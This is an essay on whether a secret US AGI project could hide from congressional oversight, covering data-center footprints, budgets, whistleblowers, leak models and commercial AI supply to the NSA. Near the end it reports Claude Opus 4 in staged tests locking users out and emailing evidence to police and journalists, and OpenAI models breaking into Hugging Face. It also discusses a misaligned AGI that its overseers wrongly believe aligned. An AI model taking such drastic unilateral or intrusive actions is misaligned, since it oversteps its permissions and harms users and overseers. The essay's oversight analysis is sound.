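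The efficiency problem is more serious for a treaty that freezes AI at today's level than for a secret project meant to lead the field. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than a threefold increase each year. A project would have to keep building to stay in front, and the leading site's power demand would still roughly double each year even with better chips.

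Training spread over many sites is harder to dismiss as a way to hide the project. Google trained its early Gemini models across several data centers, and Scher and Thiergart expect the technique to improve. A site with 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the chips that matter. A registry of the chips' owners and locations also gets a "High" rating and an estimate of under a year.

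According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. They think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million with no known owner. If one government had all of those in one place, it would have a cluster comparable to Colossus 2, although nothing suggests that anyone does. They also say that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though a site near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

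A registry would be less useful for detecting a government's own secret project. The Commerce Department or another executive agency would presumably keep it, and could exempt classified purchases. The registry would help Congress only if the committees could read the full version.

Human sources might explain what the machinery is for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say whistleblower programs are simple enough to start now, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, partly because they mainly want to know what a data center has been doing. To learn that, they look to devices on or beside the chips, but an overseer could install these only with the operator's cooperation.

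The research that precedes a large training run is much harder to notice than the run itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence among its threats, cites research on the technical advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers made about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips. A secret project would still need many more chips to learn which ideas work at scale, and that need would make it visible. But by the time builders start work on a data center, the project may have existed for a year or more as a team of researchers in an ordinary office.

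### A visible building with a hidden purpose

Residents at the Manhattan Project's sites saw the factories and the trains, but most of the workers didn't know what they were making. At its peak, about 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge, the Tennessee town that the Army built for its uranium enrichment plants. Hanford, in Washington State, where reactors made plutonium, had tens of thousands of construction workers.

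Senator Harry Truman did start asking questions. He led a committee that looked for waste in military spending, and in 1943 it came across the Hanford project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned to say that he knew all about it and that it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. A footprint helps overseers only if they are willing to press for answers, and although Truman's committee had found the project's footprint and had the power to investigate, he accepted a cabinet member's word.

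The purpose of a data center is even harder to judge from outside. Chips use electricity and give off heat whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite images probably can't distinguish an AI data center from one that does other work. According to Epoch, Colossus 2 has at least three users: SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. If one of them were working under a secret government contract, the satellite images would look the same.

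A project inside existing commercial sites would therefore add little that outsiders could see. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI computing resources under one organization would give the largest project four or five times the computing power it would otherwise have. A legal order, or contracts of the kind Aschenbrenner expects, could achieve most of this consolidation without new buildings.

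Classified data centers offer a second kind of cover, because officials already acknowledge building more of them. In 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion expansion of its cloud services for government. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI laboratories, will run its platform in secure facilities for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. The contractor Leidos will handle accreditation and security. An analyst who found a new secure building in satellite images could explain it as another classified data center.

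Still, companies cannot quickly upgrade ordinary commercial data centers to host classified networks, which use physically separate data centers with stricter security. A project that required that security would need new construction, and outsiders might notice the contracts and the guards. A project that accepted weaker security would be easier to hide but also easier to steal from.

So an AGI project would be harder to hide than a surveillance program if it had its own large site, but only slightly harder if it ran inside facilities that everyone already knows about. Even then, the physical footprint would help Congress somewhat, because a committee whose members suspected something could call the building's owner, builder and electricity supplier as witnesses and ask each of them who was using the machines.

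### What a secret request for $9 billion shows

Spending also leaves a trace, and Congress routinely sees some of it. In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies. According to the article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, the agencies had not set aside enough money for the data centers that Nvidia's newest chips need, so the CIA and the NSA could not use the latest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion. Meanwhile, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some capacity sooner.

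The request can be converted into megawatts using a published cost estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and the rest to construction, land and other equipment. At that price, $9 billion buys about 205 MW of server power, and the $800 million buys about 18 MW. Epoch's typical cost is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling, so the same $9 billion site could draw about 300 MW. For comparison, Epoch puts the first phase of Colossus 2 at $9.1 billion and 239 MW.

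The requested money would therefore pay for about three times the reported power of the NSA's Utah center, if all of it went into one data center. It would probably pay for less, because the article says that only part of the money was for infrastructure of this kind, and secure buildings may cost more than commercial ones. The agencies wanted to run models that companies had already trained, and nothing in the article suggests that they planned to train AGI.

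The request shows that the appropriations process can expose a secret purchase to at least a few legislators. The public learned of it because current and former officials talked to reporters, and the White House angrily criticized the disclosure. A project on the scale that Berg and Ho describe would be much harder to fit into a secret budget. Even their lower figure, $122 billion a year, is more than the entire American intelligence budget, which has recently been a little over $100 billion a year.

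However, private finance would weaken this check. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion, and Congress did not vote on it. If companies paid for the data centers and the government bought only secret access to them, the federal budget might show a contract for a few billion dollars, and legislators would not find the project's full cost there.

### Who sees the traces first

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. For its first years, the War Department paid for it from general military funds that Congress had approved without knowing their purpose. By early 1944 the sums had grown too large for that. In February Stimson and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House, and in June they briefed four senators, who agreed to help pass the funding without debate. In May 1945 a few members of the House Appropriations Committee visited Oak Ridge. Most of Congress learned about the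 bomb after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima that August.

The secrecy had worked much better against Congress than against Soviet intelligence, which had known about the work for years. The Soviets began receiving reports on British atomic research in 1941. In April 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, which he took as a sign of secret work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who was already spying for Moscow, joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944 and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb the following year. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, Stalin showed little surprise.

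A rival might again have the advantage with an AGI project. Foreign intelligence services constantly look for American military programs. They can buy commercial satellite images or take their own, and combine them with stolen documents and reports from informants. Epoch, a private group, measured Huawei's data center from another continent, and Chinese analysts can presumably do the same to American ones. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

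Congress has no intelligence service. The executive branch controls the American spy satellites and employs the analysts, and it would also be running the project. The law sharply restricts what the CIA and the NSA may collect inside the United States. Committee staff could use Epoch's public database, hire an imagery company, or ask utilities for information that a foreign government would have to steal, but no one on Capitol Hill has the regular job of finding secret American laboratories.

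Officials usually justify briefing very few members by the need to keep the program secret from an adversary. This history weakens that argument, because a briefing about the program's existence gives away little if the adversary can already see the site. Officials could reasonably reply that the committees would learn much more than a satellite can show, including how capable the system was and where its security was weak. That is a reason to control those details tightly, but not to hide the whole program from the committees.

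### What a rival might do

A rival government that detected the project could respond before Congress acted. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own atomic program and tested a bomb in 1949. A government that believed an American AGI project was close to success might steal the weights, speed up its own work or try to stop the project by force.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state which feared a rival's bid for dominance through AI would sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, escalating to physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in it. Since each side could wreck the other's project, in their view neither should expect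 to win a race outright. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that governments make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centers far from cities.

The argument depends on rivals learning enough, and soon enough. Beijing could estimate a site's computing power from its chillers and turbines, but could not tell from them whether a training run was about to produce something decisive. Sabotage could come too late, or a nervous government could attack a data center that was serving ordinary customers. Placing the project inside a commercial cloud would make such a mistake more likely, because the secret work and the customers' work would share a building. Deterrence also fails if the project's managers wrongly believe they have hidden it.

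The main concern for domestic oversight is that a foreign government could find the site, decide it was dangerous and damage it before the president had told more than a few members of Congress that it existed. The other members would then learn about the project during an international crisis it had caused, with little time to ask whether the government should have started it.

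## How many people would know, and who could speak out

Satellite images can show that a data center exists, but overseers need someone inside to tell them what the model there can do and how its safety tests went. Intelligence oversight has depended heavily on such people. Congress ended the telephone records program, for example, only after Edward Snowden's leak. An AGI project's staff might be more willing to speak out than intelligence officers are, but the project might need far fewer people.

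### Who has spoken out before

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) describes two whistleblowers who came before Snowden, both in less secretive agencies. Peter Buxtun worked for the US Public Health Service, whose doctors were observing Black men in Alabama with syphilis and withholding the penicillin that would have cured them. He complained internally in the 1960s, but the study ended only after he went to the press in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst, an FBI chemist, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors in the 1990s about bad science in the bureau's forensic laboratory. A later official review found that at least 26 of the FBI's 28 hair analysts had given misleading testimony.

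None of these three men took part in the wrongdoing he exposed, a point that *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) takes from the philosopher M Dentith. They came across it because they worked nearby. A project that divided its work into small sealed compartments would have fewer such witnesses than a large agency.

Insiders also have a lawful channel. Under a 1998 statute, intelligence employees and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 an intelligence officer used this procedure to complain about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld the complaint, but the inspector general told the committees that it existed, and the House impeached Trump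 that December. The statute might not cover an AI laboratory outside the intelligence agencies, whose staff would then have to rely on more general protections.

### Researchers who are used to speaking in public

Today's AI researchers are mostly civilians who publish papers, move between rival companies and argue with their employers in public. On July 28, 2026, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI progress, in case the world needs them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's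 chief scientist, and did not ask any company to slow down yet.

Signing a statement that senior executives have signed takes less courage than exposing a secret. Even so, almost a quarter of the first signatories withheld their names. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier* and counted 267 anonymous signatories and 867 named ones.

For oversight, it matters more that employees of rival companies can organize at all. Earlier in the year, Google and OpenAI staff signed a joint letter on military AI, accusing officials of trying to divide the companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their view that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Researchers in a classified project could not lawfully discuss their work with colleagues elsewhere, or even in another compartment.

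Some employees have objected to classified work for much the same reason. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees urged the company to refuse all classified AI work for the Pentagon, partly because they would not know how the military was using their technology (Quartz, *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon*, 2026). More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). A similar protest in 2018 led Google to drop Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. This time, Google had already reached an agreement, according to a media report cited in Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*.

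Companies also restrict what their staff can say. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other procedures have failed.

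A researcher who breaks a company's confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit or the loss of valuable shares, but one who discloses classified information can go to prison. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit related writing for prepublication review, in which officials check it for secrets, even after leaving their jobs. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take what Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had earned from a book about the fall of Saigon that he published without review. The government did not claim in that case that the book contained classified information. A former AGI researcher might therefore need permission to publish even a general essay on the technology's dangers.

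Vetting would also affect who could join the project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass a background check. After Snowden, the NSA began requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks and monitored its staff for unusual behavior. These measures protect the weights from spies, but they also make it harder for a whistleblower to remove evidence. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of AI security, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups working directly on the frontier model. A government competing with private employers for scarce researchers would have good reason to give other staff more freedom.

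### A secret shared by a few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the 2024 letter, thinks hardly anyone would be in a position to object. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the first AGI to stay secret for some months, known only to a few teams, the project's leaders and its security staff. He thinks the leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition or an order to stop, so they would try to keep the system secret for longer while using it to automate their own research.

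Automation would make it easier to limit how many people know about the project. Kokotajlo contrasts an AGI project with Maven and with Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google planned for China. Those projects needed more people, and employees' objections to both became public. When an AI model runs an experiment, no junior researcher has to learn what the result is for. Nolan notes that Anthropic said in June 2026 that its models were already writing most of the code merged into its codebase. Yet 533 of the company's employees were on the first day's list of signatories, so AI laboratories still employ many people. A secret project could, however, give its best model to one small team and keep everyone else on older work.

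In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people would have to judge whether the AI was aligned, meaning it had the goals its developers intended. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. They would hesitate to consult outside experts, since every new person might leak. Kokotajlo also expects the project's leaders to tell the president early, so that he would regard any later whistleblower as a traitor. He thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that this small group believes is aligned.

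Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months is about companies, which want customers to know what their products can do. A classified project would have no product launch to end the secrecy. Kokotajlo concedes that AGI would be harder to hide if training it required constant interaction with millions of customers.

### Estimating the chance of a leak

Grimes developed a mathematical model of how long groups can keep secrets, mainly to show that conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would have come apart. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the reasoning step by step. Suppose each of N insiders has a small chance p of leaking the secret in a given year. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year. If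 leaks occur at random at that rate, the chance of exposure by year t is:

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

He estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it did. PRISM, an NSA program that collected internet communications, lasted about six years, and he counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders. This gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The syphilis study gives almost the same figure, but the FBI case, with about 500 insiders over six years, gives 245 in a million. The table applies his lowest and highest values to groups of different sizes.

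| People who know | Time to even odds, lowest p | Time to even odds, highest p | Chance of a leak within nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 3,400 years | 57 years | 0.02% to 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3 years | 0.3% to 15% |
| 30,000 | 6 years | 8 months | 8% to 53% |

Grimes used the case in the bottom row to set p, so the six years there are not a prediction. The eight months beside them are the shortest time the formula can give for a group of any size, because it caps expected leaks at one a year.

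An AGI project could fall into two rows at once. Thousands of builders, technicians and guards might know that it existed, while only the top row's few dozen people knew how capable the model was or which safety tests it had failed. The project's existence could then leak within a few years, but the model's capabilities and test failures, which overseers would most need to know about, might stay hidden throughout the months that Kokotajlo worries about.

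Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes the formula for cases in which the number of insiders changes. In the original version, the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as insiders died. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) points out that this is impossible, because an exposed secret can't become secret again. The table assumes a constant number of insiders, so the error doesn't affect it. If a project replaced researchers with AI partway through, those researchers would remain potential witnesses, because they would still know what they had seen.

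### How far to trust the estimate

Hagen objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that had leaked. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, so his values of p may be too high. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks his other choices more than make up for it, especially counting the NSA's entire staff. Robbins suggests that the number who knew about PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 1,000 people knew, the same calculation puts p at about 120 in a million, and a project with 1,000 insiders would reach even odds of exposure in six years instead of 170. The model is therefore better at showing that the number of insiders matters than at predicting when a secret will come out.

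It also assumes that insiders act independently, but colleagues seldom do. Within days of OpenAI's board dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign. In a secret project, a respected scientist's resignation could encourage others to talk, and a single prosecution could frighten all of them into silence.

People also differ widely from the average. Snowden was one contractor among tens of thousands of people, but he administered computer systems and could copy documents from many programs. Kokotajlo's few dozen would all have that kind of access, but they would also be the people most committed to the project, with the most to lose if it stopped.

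Even a leak may not prompt action in time. Hagen notes that insiders' claims often fail to convince anyone, and that many conspirators need secrecy only until they have what they want. Congress took two years to act even after Snowden's documents became public. An AGI researcher who left without documents would be easier to dismiss, and the project might reach its goal while people were still debating the researcher's claims.

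### Logs and AI models as witnesses

One reply is that a project run largely by AI would need fewer human witnesses, because its computers could log every instruction and experiment for inspectors to read. Audits of computer logs do catch some kinds of abuse. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases to the Senate in which employees had deliberately misused surveillance systems over the previous decade. In one, a man on his first day with access searched six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend, and an audit found the searches four days later.

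But that man was breaking the rules. A log of the telephone records program would mostly have shown employees following orders that a court had approved, so logs are much better at exposing a disobedient employee than a bad policy. Logs also help only if someone notices what they contain. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests, according to Nolan.

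A company could supply witnesses who do not work for the government. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises to keep "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" when the military uses its models on classified work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI will also run classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, to check whether the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. So far, the evidence for this arrangement comes from OpenAI itself, and the arrangement covers the use of finished models, not the training of new ones.

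Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI model might report wrongdoing itself. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model frequently took drastic action when it found serious misconduct in tests that gave it access to a command line and told it to take initiative. It sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed evidence to journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that the model could act this way by mistake if someone gave it incomplete or misleading information. These staged tests show that a model can act this way under certain instructions, but they do not show that it would recognize abuse in a real classified program.

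Kokotajlo lists as an unsettled question whether an AI should defy its instructions and alert the public or the government if the people in charge become corrupt. In a secret project, those people would decide how to train the AI, so they could remove any tendency to report them. They would probably also keep it on computers with no outside connection, where it could reach an inspector only through a channel they chose to build.

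## Commercial use and competition from outside

Most surveillance methods have one main customer, the government, so classifying them does little economic harm. But the same general AI model can help an intelligence analyst sort intercepted messages and help an insurer write software. Classifying such a model would take a valuable product away from its buyers, while other companies kept trying to build an equivalent. Overseers could also compare the project with those companies, unless the project absorbed them.

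### The price of taking a model off the market

The leading laboratories' sales give a rough idea of the revenue at stake. The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed it before selling shares to the public and is legally liable for what it says there. OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its figures come from unnamed people. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one such person and warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past.

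| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, all of 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic's operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.57 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI's revenue, July–September 2026 | About $10 billion | Unconfirmed |
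| OpenAI's operating loss, July–September 2026 | $10.9 billion | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI's sales at a yearly rate, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Unconfirmed |

The 2025 figure is in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and the other Anthropic figures are in Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's loss comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). EconoTimes's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the rate had not changed since the end of September. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in late September, so one of the two figures is wrong or they measure different things.

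If the OpenAI figure for the third quarter is right, the two companies together sold about $27 billion of AI in three months. That is a rate of $108 billion a year, close to the entire American intelligence budget. Classification could cost less than this, because both companies spent more than they earned and customers could keep using older models if the government classified only new ones. It could also cost more, because many customers gain more from a model than they pay for it, and the sum leaves out every other laboratory.

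A closer estimate starts from Anthropic's growth. Its filings imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the government had classified every new Claude model from April onward, and sales of the old ones had stayed at that level, the company would have lost about $19 billion of revenue in six months. This probably overstates one company's loss, because new customers would have kept signing up for the old models.

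Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30. Anthropic had to take both models off the market in the meantime. Its revenue still grew by 47 percent in the next quarter, so the interruption did little lasting damage, but 18 days is too short to show what a permanent ban would do.

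A secret national project would also have to pay for its computers. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to pay with money from customers and investors. A government that took over the company and ended its sales would have to find much of that money itself or break the contracts. Private finance can hide a project's cost from Congress, but a project that gave up commercial income would probably need appropriations large enough for many legislators to notice. Its managers would therefore have a financial reason to keep part of the business open.

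### What secrecy does to research

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Each order halted the application and barred the inventor from describing the invention or seeking a patent abroad. Many of the orders covered radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross used the program to measure how secrecy affects later invention. He compared the secret inventions with others from the same period and technical fields, and tracked what companies patented afterward.

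Gross found that secrecy reduced and delayed inventions that built on the hidden ones, and kept some products from reaching the market. Companies also moved their patenting away from the fields covered by the secrecy orders, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. But the policy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

A company has little reason to invent something it can't sell or discuss. If AI companies expected the government to classify their best results, some might move their researchers to other countries or to subjects less likely to be classified. AI laboratories already keep many of their methods secret, so classification would take less published science away from other researchers than the wartime secrecy orders did, but it would take away products that thousands of companies build on. A 1951 law still lets the government impose secrecy orders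 in peacetime, sometimes on inventions that no agency paid for.

Secretive agencies have nevertheless produced some radical inventions, including the reconnaissance satellite. Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, try to explain this with a mathematical model of a researcher and a manager in a government agency. The agency has to test a new idea before developing it. The test may waste public money, cause an accident or harm people who never consented, and if it does, everyone who approved it will share the blame.

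In an open agency, the researcher can't test an idea without the manager's knowledge, and the manager refuses anything that might end in a scandal. In a secret agency, the researcher can run the test quietly and accept more of the political risk, which gets the idea through its most vulnerable phase. If the idea fails, the manager can plausibly claim ignorance. If it works, the researcher brings the manager evidence, and the manager can approve a much safer proposal.

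In the model, the researcher hides the work even when the manager wants the same outcome, and the manager chooses not to monitor the researcher even if monitoring would be free and perfect. A manager who looked would find something unsavory and have to stop it. Staying ignorant lets the manager share in any success and escape much of the blame for failure. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate the model with CORONA, the first American spy satellite program, and MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control. The same secrecy protected both the satellite and MKULTRA's experiments on people who had not agreed to them.

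These findings are consistent with Gross's because he studied what happens after an invention exists, while the model is about whether anyone tests the idea at all. An AGI project would get less of this early benefit from secrecy than the CIA did. Private investors already pay for risky AI research, and companies reward gambles that a public agency might punish its staff for taking. Secrecy would mainly help with experiments that a company would be ashamed to run in public, which are the ones overseers would most want to know about.

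The result about monitoring also means that the power to inspect does little for oversight when the overseer would rather not know. Senator Stennis showed the same preference in 1973 when he asked the CIA not to tell him what it was doing. The CIA's funding can make it easier not to know, because the agency can spend some of its money without explaining the purpose. Joseph and Poznansky quote an official of Congress's audit office, who said in 2001 that the office had not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s. Such funds could hardly pay for a gigawatt data center, but they could pay for a small team testing a dangerous idea on a few machines.

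### How long a secret lead might last

Outsiders may discover a secret without a leak. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which someone had to deliver safely. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that a shared secret key was unnecessary in principle. In what is now called public-key cryptography, each person has two matching keys and publishes one. Anyone can use the published key to lock a message, but only the owner's private key can unlock it.

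Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. It relies on how hard it is to work out which two large prime numbers someone has multiplied together. GCHQ kept the work secret and made little use of it. In 1976 two American academics, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the general idea. The next year, three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks. Their work became the basis of a large industry, and public-key methods now protect most payments and passwords sent over the internet. GCHQ acknowledged its discovery in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

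Britain's lead in public-key cryptography lasted about six years for the idea and four for the practical method. It gave the country almost no advantage, because GCHQ could not build a business around the idea or let others improve it. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, stayed secret for longer. IBM researchers discovered it around 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request, and academics did not publish it until about 1990.

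AI developers can expect a much shorter lead. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The public could therefore have a free equivalent of a secret project's model about four months after companies caught up with it. Kokotajlo guesses that developers have a frontier capability three to nine months before they announce it. Adding the two figures suggests that classification would keep a given capability out of general circulation for about seven to thirteen months.

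The estimate assumes that the companies and the open developers keep advancing at their present pace, which they might not do if the project took most of the country's advanced chips. Some open developers also train their models on the answers of closed ones, a technique called distillation, and outsiders could not do this with an unreleased model. Test scores may overstate the ability of open models, since a developer can train a model to do well on published tests. If AI progress speeds up, a four-month lead will mean a larger difference in ability than it does today.

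A short lead also weakens the case for hiding a general capability that rivals will soon have anyway. But it doesn't justify publishing the plans of a cyberattack or the weak points in a data center's security, because those details would still be dangerous after someone else had built a similar model.

### The NSA as Anthropic's customer

In 2026 the government depended on commercial AI even while punishing one of its suppliers. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On March 3, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which let the department keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts.

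The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, used them anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two unnamed sources, that the agency had Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic had limited it to about 40 organizations, only 12 of which it had publicly named. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a *New York Times* report that the White House chief of staff personally approved continued supply. The agencies were short of new chips, and Mythos could run on the older ones they had.

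The contract then under negotiation reportedly barred the model from processing Americans' data and left out the phrase "any lawful use". If so, Anthropic won a limit stricter than surveillance law, which lets the NSA handle some Americans' communications under approved procedures. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies.

Anthropic also supplied about half a dozen engineers, who worked inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The newspaper could not establish whether they took part in operations. The agency would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. These engineers are an unusual group for oversight because they know both the commercial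 model and some of its secret uses, and they have a private employer to return to.

Then, in June, the administration's export controls restricted a company that its own spies relied on, which interrupted the NSA's access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports, from two unnamed people, that some analysts would lose the newest model, although the NSA may have kept earlier versions.

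In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean, for example, using a company's own service, running a copy on government machines or having a model test the security of classified networks. A White House directive in June had encouraged agencies to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Buying from everyone is much cheaper than building a national laboratory and reduces the damage if one supplier drops out, which weakens one argument for a state AGI project. But it also gives each company less power to refuse the government's terms.

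### Yardsticks, experts and the power to refuse

Public models could help overseers judge claims about a secret one. If officials told a committee that their system couldn't plan a serious cyberattack, its staff could ask outside researchers whether a model already on sale could do it. If it could, the officials would have to explain why theirs couldn't. The comparison works best for estimating the least the secret model can do, because a model built with more computing power should usually match the best public one. It can't show how much more capable the secret model is, or whether its training has given it faults that the public model lacks.

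The open market also supports experts who do not depend on the project. Academics, rival companies and former employees can study current models and explain to Congress what a safety test would need to show. Overseers of a surveillance program have few such experts to consult, since almost everyone who knows the agency's methods has worked for it. If a project hired most of the leading researchers and bound them to secrecy, the remaining experts would gradually become less familiar with the newest systems.

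This basis for comparison could weaken even without an AGI project. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. According to Breaking Defense (2026), developers may not learn the results for their own models. At about the same time, Senator Budd wrote to ask about reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing office, to stop publishing its findings. The letter does not establish that the reports were true (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). If they were, Congress was losing a public source of measurements while the government was developing a secret one.

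Open-weight models are harder for a government to withdraw, since copies are already on other people's machines. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House has left these models out of its voluntary testing program. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release some of the more capable ones. If a project absorbed the leading American laboratories, the best model a committee in Washington could examine independently might be Chinese.

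A company's power to refuse is a different kind of check. Anthropic's dispute over AI surveillance of Americans drew press coverage and went to court, which a disagreement inside an agency would seldom have done. But a private company is an odd protector of civil liberties, because its managers are unelected and it has a commercial interest in its reputation. At most, it can deny the government its own product and make the disagreement public, and the Pentagon signed agreements with several other AI companies after Anthropic refused.

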